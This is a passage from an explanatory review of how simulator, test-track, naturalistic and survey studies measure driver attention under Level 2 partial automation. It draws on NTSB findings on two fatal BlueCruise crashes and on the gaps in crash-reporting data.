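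The participants differed too. Those on the motorway had completed extra driver training for insurance reasons, were familiar with driver assistance, and had a safety driver beside them. Eriksson attributes most of the gap to the setting, because earlier comparisons of people using in-car controls had also found faster responses on the road. But his data don't show how much of the gap came from the setting rather than the controls or the training. Training can matter a great deal. In a Google report cited in the thesis, professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 automation failures on public roads.

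### Where each kind of study can mislead

Simulator drivers cannot get hurt, and they face far more failures than commuters do. These differences can bias results in opposite directions, since people in no danger may react late, while people who expect another failure stay ready. Wang and Zhou note that risk in simulators differs from risk on roads, citing a comparison of simulated and naturalistic driving by Himmels, Parduzi and colleagues (2024). But being safe does not necessarily make people relax. In a dissertation on automated shuttles, Czaban found that people rated the simulator as more stressful than real driving, although their bodies reacted in much the same way.

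Simulator experiments may also exaggerate drowsiness. Cooper and colleagues point out that controlled experiments often prevent people from doing what they normally do to stay alert. Some secondary tasks seem to protect against fatigue, though demanding ones delay a takeover.

Participants in test-track studies know that events are staged. They also receive instructions that many owners may never read, which should make them more careful than most owners, although a test leader in the car may reassure them. Each participant can be surprised only once, so even a large track experiment yields only a few dozen responses.

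Naturalistic studies avoid staged events, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, so conditions may differ between driving with it and without it. For a fairer baseline, Fitch and colleagues (2013), whose method Cooper and colleagues describe, compared driving during phone use with the 30 seconds before it. Applying this method to Level 2 would keep the road and driver much the same, but it would fail whenever a driver switched the system on because traffic had just cleared.

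People who borrow a car are still learning how it works, and cameras may make them cautious at first. Measured rates of secondary tasks also depend on how researchers sample behaviour. Cooper and colleagues cite roadside observations that found drivers doing secondary tasks up to 32% of the time, and a large camera study that found such tasks in 52% of ordinary driving clips. A roadside observer sees each passing driver for only a moment, while a clip counts if a task occurs anywhere in it.

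The most serious limit of naturalistic road studies is that they record too few crashes. MIT's naturalistic project, as Wang and Zhou summarise it, covers 122 participants and 511,000 miles. If drivers have two police-reported crashes per million miles, roughly the American average, researchers would expect to record about one in that distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the crash rate, they would need about 1,500 crashes among drivers without the system and nearly as many among those with it. At two crashes per million miles, each group would have to drive about 750 million miles. Researchers therefore study glances and near-crashes, whose relation to real crashes under Level 2 is uncertain.

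In surveys, people can report only what they noticed and remember, and few could say how long they looked at a screen on yesterday's commute. They also want to keep seeing themselves as responsible drivers, which may have influenced what the Utah commuters said about their focus on the road. Surveys are therefore a poor measure of how drivers behave, though they remain the best way to learn what drivers believe.

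### One crash in several records

A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, offers an unusual chance to compare different kinds of record of the same few seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, describes it in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). On the night of 24 February 2024, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling on Interstate 10 in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or swerved.

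| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Gaze data, last 5 seconds | Three glances at the road, totalling at most 0.4 seconds, between glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds at the central screen |
| Driver monitor's rating, same 5 seconds | Attentive and not distracted, with medium to high confidence |
| Camera image, 2 seconds before impact | Driver upright and facing forward, left eye apparently closed and right eye partly open |
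| Data sent to Ford | Reminders to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before impact |
| Driver's account about two weeks later | Definitely paying attention, no alerts recalled, might have glanced at the screen |

The Ford travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and the driver was looking at the road for at most 13 of those metres. The camera monitor still rated him as attentive. It issued a reminder only when a driver looked away for five seconds without a break, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who looked away for just under five seconds at a time, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, could have spent 96% of the trip looking away without triggering an alert. The NTSB concluded that this design did not effectively limit distraction and recommended that Ford's new cars add up short glances over a longer period.

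Researchers could make the same mistake. None of the glances at the screen lasted two seconds, so a count of off-road glances longer than two seconds would have been zero, even though eyes were off the road at least 92% of the time. Someone coding head position from the single image might have marked the driver as attentive, and his closed eye could have been a blink.

The driver's claim that he was paying attention is hard to interpret. He had strong reasons to say so after a fatal crash, but he may also have believed it. Several quick looks up could have felt like watching the road, even though none was long enough for him to notice a stopped car.

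The gaze data are the most informative of these records, but they cover only five seconds and cannot show whether he would have looked at the navigation screen as much if he had been steering. The module that should have saved images of the road and data on the car's detection of the Honda recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power.

A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, involved a different limit of the driver monitor, which could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB found that the driver was probably using her phone, and that she was also impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Because of these other factors, researchers cannot tell from this crash how much of the danger came from automation.

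### Whether inattention shows up in crash totals

If drivers look away more with Level 2 on, crash totals might rise. Researchers cannot check this simply by counting crashes reported to the government. A US federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2, but they can report only those they hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

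The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and where their information came from. It concluded that the federal database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes. If one company learns of 90 through automatic crash data and the other learns of 20 through customer complaints, the first company's system will appear more dangerous.

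Even a complete count would need the miles driven with the system on, divided by road type. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use Level 2 mostly on motorways. In this invented example, the system has no effect on safety:

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on motorways, at 1 crash per million miles | 90% | 40% |
| Share of miles on other roads, at 3 crashes per million miles | 10% | 60% |
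| Crashes per million miles, all roads | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The crash rate is 45% lower with the system on, entirely because of where people use it. The difference in roads also distorts the comparison when a manufacturer sets its Level 2 crash rate against a national average for all roads, and the manufacturer's cars may also be newer and have better emergency braking.

Insurance and police records avoid the reporting gap because they do not depend on the manufacturer. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, studies claims per insured vehicle, so it does not need to compare miles driven with the system on and off. Wang and Zhou list Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2025), an IIHS study of crash rates, among the first to estimate Level 2's overall effect on safety. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and HLDI's analyses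 found little sign of a benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

Crash records usually show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on, so comparing cars with and without the system understates any effect of using it. Suppose 15% of a driver's crashes would happen on motorways and she uses Level 2 for a third of her motorway driving. About 5% of her crashes would then be likely to happen while the system is on. If Level 2 doubled her risk during that driving, her total crashes would rise by 5%, and if it halved the risk, they would fall by 2.5%. Detecting a 5% change would take more than 6,000 crashes among cars with the system and as many among cars without it.

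Buyers who choose the system may also drive differently from those who do not. One check is to compare the equipped and unequipped cars on slow local roads, where few people use Level 2. If the equipped cars crash less there too, their drivers or other equipment probably explain part of the difference.

The lack of a clear rise in crashes is therefore weak evidence that drivers are paying attention. The effect of extra inattention on crashes could be too diluted to detect, or longer following distances and steadier steering could offset it. The results do count against large safety benefits in everyday use, which matters particularly for manufacturers that describe Level 2 as a safety feature.

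### Whether attention falls or rises

Most simulator experiments found weaker attention under automation, while the Utah road experiments found little change in novices. Results also differ within each setting, so this contrast alone does not show that simulators exaggerate the problem. Detection declined steeply in Greenlee's simulator, where some hazards appeared only briefly, but stayed near 99% in Scanlon's, where they remained in view. On real roads, Tesla owners in MIT's study looked away more as soon as they switched Autopilot on.

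Differences in measurement and supervision explain much of the disagreement between the Utah and MIT results. The Utah novices answered a buzzer with a researcher beside them, while MIT's cameras recorded where owners looked in everyday driving. Both results can be right, because a driver may be as alert as usual and still spend less time watching the road. For example, a driver could answer every buzz promptly while reading a text message.

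Tired people became sleepier under automation both in NASA's simulators and on a Swedish motorway, although the effect on the motorway was slight. This agreement in direction is relative validity in a loose sense, because the two teams used different people and procedures.

It is also unclear why most naturalistic studies found that drivers did more secondary tasks with Level 2 on, while Cooper and colleagues, who had a better baseline but only 30 drivers, found little difference from days without it. Researchers could measure the influence of the setting itself by giving the same people the same hazard-detection task for an hour in a simulator and an hour in a real car, in random order.

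### Whether drivers respond in time

MIT's annotators reviewed tricky situations and found that Autopilot users handled all of them, but 28% of drivers on the Volvo test track hit the obstacle. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers selected events. The MIT team started from system disengagements, which leave out hazards that nobody noticed, while the Volvo team recorded how every driver responded to a failure.

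The track result is a rate of crashes per dangerous failure, not per mile. Suppose a car ignores an obstacle like the one on the track once every 100,000 miles. Drivers would meet about 1.1 such obstacles in MIT's 112,500 Autopilot miles. If they hit 28% of them, the expected number of crashes would be about 0.3, with a 73% chance of none. MIT's crash-free record is therefore compatible with the poor responses on the track.

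The two studies probably contradict each other partly because the cars differed, with early Autopilot failing often enough to keep its users wary. Repeating both studies with better methods would not remove that difference.

In a test-track study, 8 of 30 drivers using Level 2 automation crashed into an inflatable car in their lane, while none of the 15 drivers who steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control did. Both groups drove on the same track with the same inflatable car, knew they were in an experiment, had staff on board and received no warning. These artificial conditions may have changed how many people crashed, but they do not readily explain why only drivers with automated steering did.
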